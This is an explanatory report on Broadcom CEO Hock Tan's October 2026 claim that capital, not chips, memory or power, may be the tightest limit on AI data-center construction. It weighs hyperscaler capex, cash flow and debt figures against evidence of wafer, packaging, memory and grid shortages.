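# Hock Tan's October 2026 warning that capital may limit AI infrastructure more than chips

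## What Hock Tan and Lip-Bu Tan said in Singapore

On 12 October 2026 Hock Tan, the chief executive of the American chip company Broadcom, told a conference in Singapore that a lack of capital "might be the biggest constraint" on the AI industry, ahead of any shortage of semiconductors, memory or electricity. Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of Intel, sat on the same panel and also named capital and its cost as the challenge facing the industry. Until then, most of the debate about the limits of AI construction had been about whether factories could make enough chips and whether power grids could supply the data centers.

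Hock Tan and Lip-Bu Tan spoke at the first DBS Asia Future Forward Conference, organized by the Singapore bank DBS. The bank expected some 700 business leaders, entrepreneurs and investors to attend (DBS, 2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, also spoke there, with the bank's chief executive, Tan Su Shan. Local coverage such as AsiaOne's *Reskilling and upskilling workers amid AI adoption the harder but more sustainable* (2026) dealt with Wong's remarks on jobs, while international news agencies and business outlets did most of the reporting on the chip panel.

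Broadcom's main AI product is the custom accelerator, an AI chip designed for one customer. It also sells processors that move data between machines. Its AI chip revenue has totalled about $68 billion since late 2023, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in the Fortune article *‘They are in a casino’*. That includes $16.7 billion in the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026, more than three times the figure a year earlier. Intel makes central processing units, the general-purpose chips in ordinary servers. Demand for them has jumped because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software, need them to run their tools. Intel said in September that it could meet only half of its orders, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Intel, Broadcom CEOs flag AI industry challenges at financial event*.

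Both companies had also been raising money. 龙 pointed out in *英特尔和博通CEO同日警告*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that Broadcom was seeking more than $50 billion from investors such as Apollo and Blackstone to pay for the chips it makes for OpenAI, and that Intel had sold about $20 billion of new shares in August. The two men therefore had both recent experience of what investors would fund and a stake in it.

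### What a data center costs and who pays for it

An AI data center is a large building full of chips and the equipment that keeps them running. Accelerators do the arithmetic for training a model or answering a user's question. Central processors direct the work, memory chips hold data for quick access, and network chips connect the machines. The data center also needs transformers, backup power, cooling and a grid connection. Electricity is so important that the industry measures data centers by the power they can draw, in gigawatts.

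All of this has to be in place before any of it earns money. 박 (2026) explained Hock Tan's warning in these terms in *브로드컴 CEO "AI 성장 걸림돌은 반도체 아닌 자본*, an article for the Korean outlet iNews24. Customers pay for the building and the power equipment as well as the chips, so the industry can slow down if they cannot raise the money, even when chipmakers produce plenty of chips.

Several kinds of company are building AI infrastructure. Hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, build data centers for their own use and rent out part of the capacity. Frontier labs, of which OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known, develop the most capable AI models. They rent much of their computing and have begun to commission their own chips. Smaller specialists build data centers and lease them out. Shareholders and lenders fund all of these companies, putting up money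 years before a site earns it back. The people and businesses that pay for AI services ultimately have to cover the costs.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require for funding it. Suppose a company pays for a $10 billion data center with $6 billion of loans at 6 percent and $4 billion from shareholders who want 12 percent. Each year it owes the lenders $360 million in interest and has to earn another $480 million to satisfy the shareholders. The total is 8.4 percent of the $10 billion, before the company sets aside anything for equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete. If the shareholders decide that AI is riskier than they had thought and ask for 15 percent, the cost of capital rises to 9.6 percent, even though interest rates have not changed.

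A binding constraint, or bottleneck, is the input that limits how much gets built, so adding more of any other input changes nothing. A company with chips for ten data centers, power for eight and money for six can build only six, however many more chips it gets. Money can be the constraint in two ways. Investors may demand a return so high that the project becomes unprofitable, or they may refuse to fund it on any terms the builder could accept. Hock Tan's phrase covers both, but the evidence for each is quite different.

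### How strongly Hock Tan put it

Reports differ on how strong the warning was. Osmonbekov took the words "might be the biggest constraint" from the American broadcaster CNBC, and Deutscher, who also drew on CNBC's coverage, quoted the same words. The news agency Reuters reported more firmly that capital "will be the biggest constraint facing the company", which applies the warning to Broadcom rather than the AI industry. The Utah broadcaster KSL republished the Reuters dispatch as *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*.

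The hedged version is better evidence of how sure Hock Tan was, because it is a quotation and the Reuters line is a paraphrase. Some of the Chinese coverage dropped the "might". 金融界's *英特尔、博通CEO警告算力基础设施需求仍将超过供应，资金获取能力或成AI热潮主要制约* (2026) quotes him as saying "I think the biggest constraint may be capital", while 龙's article has "I think the biggest constraint is capital". 李's *博通CEO：许多AI投资者如同赌场赌徒，AI发展最大制约因素是资本* keeps the "may" in the body but not in the headline. These are presumably translations of one English sentence, so they should not count as independent evidence, least of all the 金融界 article, which carries a notice that AI generated it from third-party data.

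It is harder to tell whether Hock Tan meant the industry or his own company. According to Reuters, he said Broadcom was overcoming its shortages of memory and of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, and that capital was the next constraint. In 龙's account, he said demand for computing exceeds what "we" can supply. He may well have moved between the two meanings. They are close anyway, since capital would limit Broadcom's AI sales largely by leaving its customers unable to pay for everything they want to order.

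A recording would help confirm the quotations. On 13 October, the financial news site MarketWatch reported in *Was Broadcom CEO bullish or bearish on AI?* (2026) that it had asked Broadcom and DBS for a recording or a transcript. Two days later, Osmonbekov still relied on CNBC and Bloomberg for the quotations.

### What the two men forecast

Alongside the warning, Hock Tan said that the industry had hit one supply bottleneck after another over the past two years, and that some would ease as manufacturers added capacity. *博通、英特尔CEO警告资金成为AI扩张瓶颈，美股多只半导体股下跌* (郑, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported him saying that the memory shortage might be over in a year and the wafer shortage in 2028 or 2029. He also expected electricity supply to improve as new infrastructure came into service, but he seems to have given no date for this.

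He said demand for computing would exceed supply until 2029 or even 2030.

These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the warning if "biggest constraint" is taken literally. If wafers stay short until 2028, they will limit construction until then, and extra money will mostly raise their price. Hock Tan may have meant that hardware is the main limit now and money will be later, which fits the future tense in the Reuters dispatch. Or he may have meant that the constraint differs by company, since a hyperscaler with plenty of cash may still be short of chips, while a lab that has already reserved its chips may need a loan. The published quotations do not show which he meant.

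The word "demand" is also ambiguous. In ordinary speech it includes all the computing customers want at today's prices, but a chipmaker can book only the part that somebody finances. Demand in the ordinary sense could therefore exceed supply through 2030 even if much of it never became orders. Hock Tan said demand could slow if businesses adopt advanced models less quickly than the industry expects, or if the models stop improving.

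Lip-Bu Tan was just as confident about the near term. He thought a marked slowdown was unlikely in the next two to three years because more businesses were adopting AI and needed more computing to run it. Osmonbekov, citing Bloomberg, reported that he also thought hardware could stay scarce over that period. However, according to 박, he said growth in memory chips might slow before growth in other kinds of chip, a possibility that mattered a good deal to investors in Korea.

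Lip-Bu Tan expressed this optimism alongside his remark on money. Deutscher quoted him as saying, "if there's any challenge in the front, it's capital and the cost of capital". In the longer run, he added, people want to see the return on their investment. He phrased the challenge conditionally, and he ranked capital first among the problems ahead without predicting that it would stop construction.

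Lip-Bu Tan also said that Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and run, were spreading fast and were "good enough" for many users on a budget. He named DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. 龙 inferred that if cheap models satisfy many customers, the owners of the most expensive computing will find it harder to earn their money back, which should worry investors. Lip-Bu Tan was more optimistic. He called open source the best way to make AI efficient and expected the market to sort out which models suit which uses.

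### Who brought up interest rates

The coverage does not attribute the point about higher interest rates to Hock Tan, though it is easy to read it that way. *Vd:ar pekar ut en möjlig flaskhals i AI-boomen* (Stenlund, 2026), an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, places his warning directly under a subheading that translates as "Higher rates make it more expensive", but the sentence on rates and bond yields comes several lines later, as background in Stenlund's own voice. The 金融界 article also explains how rising bond yields push up the cost of building data centers and buying chips, without attributing the explanation to either executive. This explanation may well have started with CNBC's reporter, since Stenlund cited CNBC for the two men's remarks and the Chinese article covers much the same ground with the same quotations.

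The phrase "cost of capital" is Lip-Bu Tan's. 郑 also reported him as saying that this cost was rising for AI companies, which is the closest either man came to discussing interest rates in the published accounts. But the cost of capital can rise even when general interest rates don't. In the invented example above, it rose because shareholders wanted a higher return for bearing risk. Lenders can also charge more for risk by widening the credit spread, the extra interest a borrower pays above a government bond of the same length. Tan Su Shan seems to have meant something similar. 李 reported her as saying that, after such heavy spending, the market was reassessing the risks of financing AI.

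If the problem is government bond yields, a cut in interest rates would relieve it, and other borrowers would be affected as well as AI builders. If investors have grown warier of AI in particular, lower rates would help only a little. In the quotations published so far, Hock Tan spoke of capital and Lip-Bu Tan spoke of its cost, while reporters brought up bond yields. Hock Tan may have mentioned rates as well, and only a recording or a transcript could rule that out.

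### The casino remark and the fall in chip shares

Hock Tan's comments about investors drew more attention that day than his warning about capital. "A lot of investors have no clue what they are investing in," he said, according to Bloomberg, which Osmonbekov quoted. He said such investors set "very extreme expectations" and then find that "it's almost like they are in a casino". Elon Musk, who runs the rocket and AI company SpaceX, replied "No crying in the casino" on his social network X.

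Journalists disagreed about whom Hock Tan was mocking. Bloomberg reported that he compared AI investors in general to gamblers, which would mean he was criticizing people for buying AI shares without understanding them. The Hong Kong Economic Journal, according to MarketWatch, reported that he meant only people who sell their shares too quickly on short-term data, such as OpenAI's $50 billion of annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), a figure that had moved markets the week before. Hock Tan discussed that figure on the panel and added that OpenAI was still losing money because of what it spends on training.

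The quoted words fit Bloomberg's reading better, since "no clue what they are investing in" is an odd thing to say only of sellers. Deutscher took a middle position, presenting the casino line as a comment on the sharp swings in AI stocks. In Hong Kong, 李 (2026) reported the casino comparison under the headline *AI晶片需求續強 博通英特爾高層齊稱未見泡沫*, in which both executives say they see no bubble. Rich Privorotsky, a trader at Goldman Sachs, told clients or colleagues more bluntly that the comments had been "taken wildly out of context" and that both companies had reaffirmed very strong demand. Wolf Richter, who writes the financial blog Wolf Street, thought the gambling comparison contained some truth, because nobody yet knows how AI labs or their customers will make a profit.

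Either way, the remark was about people who trade shares, so it is weak evidence on whether banks and bond investors will keep financing data centers. The coverage that confused the two groups made the panel sound gloomier than it was.

Chip shares fell in New York that day. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, lost 2.7 percent. Broadcom fell 1.9 percent and Intel 3.2 percent. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost 1.3 percent. In Seoul the next day, SK Hynix was down more than 7 percent during trading and Samsung Electronics more than 5 percent.

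MarketWatch noted that commentators had cited Hock Tan's remarks as a reason for the slump. 박 attributed the fall in American shares to worry about AI investment and to profit-taking by investors locking in earlier gains. The figures don't show how much each cause contributed, and some of them fit poorly with the explanation that investors feared a shortage of capital. Broadcom, which Hock Tan runs, fell by less than the index. Of the American companies that 郑 listed, the memory chip maker SanDisk fell the most, by 6 percent, and Micron, another memory maker, fell 3.9 percent. Investors in those two companies had heard Hock Tan say that the memory shortage might be over in a year, which would be bad for memory prices even if every data center got its funding.

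## The view that money is the tightest limit

Neither executive spelled out a full argument in Singapore, as far as the published accounts go. Their remarks on shortages, together with the spending plans of the big cloud companies, are enough to reconstruct one in four steps:

1. A shortage of chips, memory or power raises prices, and higher prices pay for new factories and power plants. Physical shortages therefore ease in time.
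2. Somebody has to buy each additional chip and the data center around it. As supply eases, the sum to finance grows.
3. The buyers' own businesses no longer bring in enough cash to cover that sum.
4. Lenders and shareholders have to supply the rest, and they can refuse.

龙 wrote that the capital problem is different in nature from earlier hardware shortages. One reason to think so is that a higher price doesn't always attract more money. A chipmaker that sees wafer prices double will want to build another factory, but a lender offered double the usual interest rate may decide that the borrower is desperate and lend nothing.

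### A larger supply means a larger bill

The first step is fairly well supported for memory and wafers, since Hock Tan could name rough dates for the end of both shortages. If the second step is right, spending should rise as more hardware becomes available, and so far it has. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft after their third-quarter results. In January the four companies expected to spend more than $640 billion in 2026. By the end of October they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, and had already spent more than $515 billion.

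The October total was slightly lower than July's because Microsoft had cut its own figure by $5 billion. Microsoft made the cut because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. This is the second step in reverse, since Microsoft had less to pay for when less hardware arrived.

The companies have not yet given figures for 2027, but Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" and Google said its capex would "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them. Stock analysts' forecasts in July were similar. Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*, which reproduces charts from the fund manager Vanguard, gives the consensus for the same four companies plus Oracle, a software company that has become a large builder of data centers. The five spent $416 billion in 2025, and analysts expected them to spend $777 billion in 2026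 and $1.08 trillion in 2027.

The weakness in this step is that part of today's spending reflects the high price of scarce memory. Each data center should cost less once the shortage ends, so total spending will grow only if the number of data centers rises faster than the cost of each one falls. The forecasts suggest that it will, but analysts forecasting during a shortage may be assuming that its prices will last.

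### What the buyers can pay for themselves

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in before it invests anything, and free cash flow is what remains after capex. The research group Epoch AI fitted growth trends to the operating cash flow and capex in the five companies' quarterly filings, from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow was growing by about 23 percent a year and capex by about 70 percent. On those trends, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

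CSC Financial, a Chinese broker, calculated that the four largest cloud companies' cash capex in the third quarter was 108 percent higher than a year earlier, while their operating cash flow was only 10.4 percent higher. Their combined free cash flow was minus $25 billion. Fitzgerald puts the rise in capex at 84 percent, probably because its measure includes finance leases, which commit a company to future payments but take little cash at signing. Only Microsoft still covered its spending from operating cash flow. 中财网's *北美云厂商Capex激增拖累现金流 但AI订单2.5万亿锁定长期增长* (2026), a summary of brokers' research, put the shortfall of three companies at about $44.7 billion. If those are the other three, Microsoft had roughly $20 billion left over.

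| Billions of dollars | 2026 capex, as expected in January | 2026 capex, as expected in October | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 | negative |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 | negative |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 170 | about 45 | positive |
| All four | 640 or more | 720–740 | over 210 | −25 |

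Free cash flow turned negative at two of the companies sooner than the trend implied. Epoch AI's trend lines cross in early 2027 for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and in the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. Alphabet's free cash flow had already turned negative by July 2026, and Meta's was negative in the third quarter of 2026.

However, a single quarter's cash flow can mislead. Alphabet's cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and the company attributed part of its negative cash flow to a European Commission fine and a stock of its own AI chips that it was preparing to sell. Amazon collects much of its cash in the last quarter of the year. According to Fitzgerald, the four companies together still had $62.4 billion of free cash flow over the twelve months to September, down from $209.1 billion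 a year earlier.

A rough estimate of the 2027 gap assumes that the five companies' operating cash flow in 2026 equals their $777 billion of capex, which is about what Epoch AI's trends imply. If cash flow then grows by 23 percent, it reaches $956 billion in 2027, $124 billion less than the $1.08 trillion that analysts expect the companies to spend. If it grows by 10.4 percent, as in the third quarter, the gap is about $222 billion.

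The actual need for outside money is larger than either figure, because the calculation offsets Oracle's deficit with Microsoft's surplus, though Microsoft has no reason to fund Oracle. It also leaves out dividends, as well as the frontier labs and specialist data-center builders, which have far less cash coming in. However, The Decoder pointed out that four of the five companies, all but Oracle, hold large cash reserves that they could spend first.

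Epoch AI noted that all five companies are increasingly profitable. A company pays for a server upfront but deducts its cost from profit over several years, so profits can rise while cash falls.

### How much AI companies have borrowed

The best-known total for AI-related debt comes from Bank of America. In September 2026, its analysts counted $1.374 trillion borrowed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, according to a report on the Chinese site 金融界. The total covers company borrowing, securitized products (bundles of loans or leases that banks resell as bonds) and loans to individual projects. Borrowers had raised $635.1 billion of it, or 46 percent, since the start of 2026.

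The US Federal Reserve reached a similar figure by counting differently. Its Financial Stability Report of 13 November, summarized in *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), put debt for advanced computing at more than $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31 percent of the bonds that non-financial companies with good credit ratings sold in 2026, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. The Fed also said that strong cash flow had reduced the hyperscalers' need to borrow until this year, which is close to the third step of the argument.

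Other totals for 2026 are much smaller, mostly because they cover less of the borrowing. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) put bonds from the five big companies alone at $228 billion to $296 billion. The Fed's measure includes some private sales to large institutions but not the private placements that a borrower negotiates directly with a few lenders, so even the largest total misses some of the borrowing.

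Debt is also only part of what the companies owe. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reported that seven companies had about $3 trillion of AI commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) broke this down into more than $1 trillion of leases that have yet to begin and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts. It put the same companies' ordinary debt at a little over $800 billion in the middle of the year. The commitments and the debt can't simply be added together, because many of the commitments fall due years from now and some of the guarantees may never cost anything. Still, the companies have already promised much of their future spending. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September.

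These totals are good evidence that AI construction now depends on outside money, but they do little to show that such money is scarce, because they include only money that lenders provided.

The share of the world's lending that AI builders already take may be the more telling figure. Cloud companies and data-center developers sold nearly $368 billion of bonds in the first ten months of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier, 金融界 reported at the end of October. That was about a third of the growth in all bond sales worldwide. In *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing*, Tiarsmith (2026) reported JPMorgan's comparison of this debt with the US government's long-term borrowing. Another sixfold rise would take the builders' bond sales to about $2.2 trillion, a third of what all governments, banks and companies sold in those ten months. Lenders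 would be unlikely to absorb that much without asking for better terms.

### Why lenders and shareholders might refuse

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a company that needs to borrow may still be able to. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October, "We can fund this plan."

People who worry about a refusal to finance AI mostly worry that it will come suddenly. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had warned that disappointing returns "could trigger a sudden pullback in financing". The boom in capital spending could then become a long slump. That pullback has not happened, and under this warning money becomes the limit only if AI earns less than investors hope.

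Shareholders have shown some unease. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore wrote in February that negative free cash flow for the hyperscalers as a group would be a major "red flag", according to Fortune (2026). When Alphabet's turned negative in July, at least six firms cut their target prices for its shares. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Fortune (2026) that it was "kind of a negative milestone". A company whose share price falls can still raise money by selling shares, but it has to give up a larger stake for the same sum.

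Lenders have also become slightly choosier. Bank of America Institute's *Can the AI buildout keep building?* (2026) described funding in August as available but "less automatic", with lenders charging more for risk in some parts of the market. Three months later, the Fed found that overall corporate bond spreads were still below their long-run median.

The same Bank of America publication estimates how much more the hyperscalers could spend each year before the boom looks stretched. The limit is about $85 billion measured against the size of the economy, about $230 billion against the companies' sales, and $250 billion to $370 billion against their earnings. Analysts expect capex to rise by roughly $300 billion in 2027, which would far exceed the limit based on the economy but fall within the range based on earnings. Which measure lenders use will therefore matter a good deal.

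### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that in some year suppliers can deliver enough chips and memory for 30 gigawatts of data centers, grids can connect 25 gigawatts, and buyers can fund 20. The industry builds only 20 gigawatts because money is the tightest limit, and hardware for the other 10 gigawatts goes unsold or unmade.

Now suppose chipmakers open new factories and can deliver 40 gigawatts. Grids can still connect only 25 and buyers can still fund only 20, so the industry still builds 20. If lenders instead finance another 8 gigawatts, construction rises to 25, the most the grids can connect.

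The example assumes that hardware prices stay the same, but they would probably fall with so much spare capacity. If buyers can raise $1 trillion and a gigawatt costs $50 billion, they can build the 20 gigawatts above. If the glut of chips lowers the cost to $40 billion, the same $1 trillion pays for 25 gigawatts. More chips would then have increased construction by lowering its cost.

Hock Tan's claim depends both on money being short and on chip prices holding up when chips become plentiful. Prices might hold up if chipmakers cut production to protect their margins, but a long shortage of capital would put chipmakers under heavy pressure to discount.

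### How demand can exceed supply when money is short

Hock Tan's forecast that demand will exceed supply until 2029 or even 2030 may conflict with this view. If he meant demand that buyers can pay for, then they can fund more gigawatts than suppliers can deliver, and capital is not the limit for the industry as a whole in those years. The third-quarter results suggest that buyers can pay for much of the demand. *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, described cloud companies with sold-out computing capacity and orders running into 2028, even as free cash flow turned negative.

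The warning can be read as a forecast for the years after the wafer shortage ends, around 2028 or 2029. The consensus forecasts that Vanguard collected fit this reading. They show capex rising to $1.19 trillion in 2028 and then staying roughly flat, at $1.15 trillion in 2029 and $1.17 trillion in 2030, so spending levels off at about the time when wafers should become easier to get. This is weak evidence, though, because analysts rarely have much to go on for years that far ahead, and they often write down a flat line when they don't know.

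The other possibility is that capital already limits the weaker borrowers, while companies with plenty of cash compete for scarce chips. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that suppliers can deliver 20 gigawatts. Rich companies want 18 and can pay for all of it, while weaker companies want 12 but can pay for only 5. Funded orders total 23 gigawatts, so hardware is the limit and the industry builds 20. The weaker companies could still truthfully say that they are short of capital. If someone lent them enough for the other 7 gigawatts, they would bid against the rich companies for the same 20. Prices would rise and some chips would go to different owners, but the industry would still build 20 gigawatts.

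Oracle and Microsoft are the obvious real companies to compare. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Oracle's capex came to 174 percent of its operating cash flow in its 2026 financial year, up from 47 percent four years earlier, and that its credit rating was one notch above junk. Microsoft paid for its third-quarter spending with its own cash but still had to scale back its plans because capacity arrived late. Oracle is only a partial example of a company limited by capital, because it was planning to raise another $45 billion to $50 billion, and its weak credit doesn't show that lenders had turned it away.

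This reading also explains why Broadcom's chief executive in particular would worry. If OpenAI cannot pay for the custom accelerators that Broadcom designed with it, Amazon cannot simply buy them instead, although another chip designer might want the wafers. Capital could therefore limit Broadcom's sales while chips remain the limit for everyone else. The evidence for 2026 fits this explanation better than an industry-wide shortage of capital, but the forecast for later years is still unresolved.

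### Who else holds the view

Others had made much the same point before October. In *Broadcom's debt push signals AI compute is becoming Wall Street asset class*, an August article for the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, Yu (2026) called financing a "second bottleneck" alongside the supply of chips. Yu argued that frontier labs now want projects of several gigawatts, which cost more than they can pay for in the usual ways.

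A Barchart commentary for investors gave a different reason, arguing that companies have to commit cash early to secure scarce parts ahead of their competitors, so each hardware shortage uses up money and the balance sheet becomes a bottleneck too. Its example was Broadcom's agreement to supply OpenAI with 10 gigawatts of accelerators, where it was unclear who would finance the first 1.3 gigawatts. On this account, the two explanations are compatible because a shortage of chips helps to cause a shortage of money. Alphabet's purchase commitments offer some support for this argument.

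Chip industry analysts only partly support the view that money is the tightest limit. Research firms discussed the outlook for American data centers at SEMICON West, a chipmaking trade show, in the same week as the Singapore panel. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) lists the obstacles they named: power and the grid, the speed of construction, immature technology, and the pressure of funding so much capital spending. They agreed with Hock Tan that money could slow the expansion, but Liu's summary does not rank it above the other three obstacles. In August, Bank of America Institute expected power, labor and supply chains to increasingly shape the pace of construction while capital remained available.

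## The view that chips, memory and power are still the tightest limits

On 15 October 2026, three days after the Singapore panel, TSMC told analysts that it had seen no sign of weaker demand for chips. TSMC is the Taiwanese company that manufactures advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD and most other AI chip designers, so if data-center builders run short of money, its orders should eventually fall. According to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, TSMC estimates demand itself, taking into account customers' finances, data-center construction progress and power supply. The estimate still exceeded what TSMC could produce, and the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

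The case for physical limits depends on how slowly the supply of chips, memory and power grows, because extra money adds few data centers until more factories and power connections are ready.

### Advanced wafers and packaging

Even with enough money, a chip factory takes years to build. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts in July that developing a new generation of chip technology, building capacity for it and bringing it to full production now takes five to seven years (transcript of *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

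Extra factories for an existing generation come sooner. TSMC is adding capacity for its 3-nanometer generation, which brought in a third of its wafer revenue in the third quarter. (The number is a label, and smaller numbers mean newer generations.) According to a Chinese transcript of the October call, posted on Wallstreetcn, production should start in the first half of 2027 at a plant in Tainan, in the third quarter of 2027 in Arizona, and in 2028 at a second new plant in Tainan and one in Japan. These dates fit reasonably well with Hock Tan's guess that the wafer shortage will end in 2028 or 2029.

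TSMC has the money to expand. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, and it plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026. The supply of chipmaking equipment may be a bigger problem. In July TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion. By October he acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply, though he said TSMC had prepared well in advance with its suppliers.

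In the meantime, TSMC is getting what it can out of existing plants, for instance by converting 5-nanometer machines to 3-nanometer work. It is also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, the chip factory project that Tesla and SpaceX started, provided that TSMC runs the plant. TSMC expects capacity for 2-nanometer chips, its newest generation, to more than double in 2027, but from a low base, since they brought in only 8 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter. Its total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, 박 reported.

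A finished wafer needs advanced packaging before it can yield usable AI chips. In this step, TSMC joins the accelerator to stacks of memory in one unit so that data can move between them fast enough. Wei said in July that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He was answering an analyst's question about EMIB-T, a rival packaging technology from Intel, which he welcomed because more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. Companies rarely welcome competitors, so his remark is more believable than an ordinary claim of strong demand. It also implies that some customers were limited by packaging rather than by the supply of wafers.

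Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the size of the largest pattern a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, and is developing packages nine and fourteen times the size of that pattern. Larger packages hold more computing power, but each one probably takes up more of the packaging lines' capacity, so the number of packages produced may grow more slowly than that capacity.

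### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the accelerator. SK Hynix, the Korean company that supplies it to Nvidia, said in October that the memory shortage could last through 2030. According to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026), customers had signed long-term agreements for more than half of the company's 2027 and 2028 production capacity.

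Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, had been gloomier in July. He predicted that the 2027 shortage would be the worst in the industry's history and that demand would still exceed capacity after 2030, as 권 (2026), in *곽노정 "2027년 메모리 공급난 역대 최악"…美·日·동남아 팹 검토*, reported from a Reuters interview. Chey Tae-won, chairman of the parent company SK Group, expected demand to grow by more than 50 percent in 2027 and the supply gap to widen, according to 조 (2026), in *최태원 "내년 메모리 수요 50% 이상 증가… 美에도 팹 지어야*. Moon (2026), in *South Korea’s SK chief warns AI memory shortage could turn geopolitical*, reported that Chey expected demand to far exceed supply through 2027 even with new factories.

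Hock Tan thought the memory shortage might be over in a year, so either he or SK Hynix is likely to be badly wrong. Both have a commercial interest in what they predict. SK Hynix sells memory, and customers who expect a long shortage are more willing to sign multiyear contracts. Broadcom's customers have to buy memory to go with its chips, and Broadcom would like them to have more money left over. The contracts are still some evidence for a longer shortage, since the customers who signed them evidently did not expect memory to be plentiful and cheap by late 2027.

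A new memory plant needs land, electricity, water and skilled workers. Kwak was weighing these and production costs as he considered the United States, Japan and Southeast Asia for SK Hynix's next wafer plant. The company plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion won in 2025. It also plans to return 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders, much of it from a one-off gain on its stake in the Japanese memory maker Kioxia.

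SK Hynix is not short of money if it can pay out more than twice what it invests in capacity each year. It may be unable to build any faster, or it may be holding back because memory makers have lost heavily in past gluts and it isn't sure the AI boom will last. If it is holding back, the shortage is partly a choice that depends on what SK Hynix believes about its customers' future finances.

### Server processors

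Intel's shortage looks the most severe. The company said in September that it could meet only about half of its orders, and buyers cannot easily turn to other suppliers. Most other companies that design server processors have TSMC make them, and Wei said in July that processors and AI accelerators use the same kind of leading-edge technology. TSMC has to divide its wafers between the two, so easing the processor shortage leaves fewer wafers for Nvidia or Broadcom.

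For this reason, several inputs can be scarce at once, even though a strict bottleneck is a single input. Suppose one data center has enough accelerators but lacks processors, and another has the reverse. If TSMC shifts some wafers from accelerators to processors, the first can open, but the second has to wait longer. The industry could finish more data centers overall only if total wafers increased or if each site's supplies better matched its needs.

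### Grid connections and power equipment

By 2027 a single server rack in an advanced data center could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) projection reported in Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Before a utility can connect a large site, which has thousands of racks, it has to check whether its network can carry the load. It may then need new transmission lines, transformers and power plants, each with its own suppliers and permits.

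A chart in the IEA's June 2026 slides, *Key questions on energy and AI*, shows the delays in years for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* adds that supply chains for turbines and transformers tightened over the past year, and that the number of proposed data centers is straining the authorities that approve them.

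The IEA published its latest long-term forecast, *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), in November. Asianet Newsable (2026) summarized its findings on data centers in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The IEA projects that, under governments' stated policies, data centers will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. It named delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as the limits on growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids can now support, and the IEA does not expect all of them to go ahead.

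The IEA's projection for 2030 implies that growth in data centers' electricity use will slow slightly, although analysts expected the five biggest spenders to raise their capex by 87 percent in 2026. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World (2026) in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge*, so reaching 1,000 by 2030 requires growth of about 15.6 percent a year. In 2025, use grew by 17 percent across all data centers and by 50 percent in AI-focused ones, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

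According to the June slides, the agency's central outlook to 2030 stayed close to the one it published in 2025 because bottlenecks in energy and technology supply were holding back construction. If a large increase in spending barely changes how much the industry can build, money is not the tightest limit.

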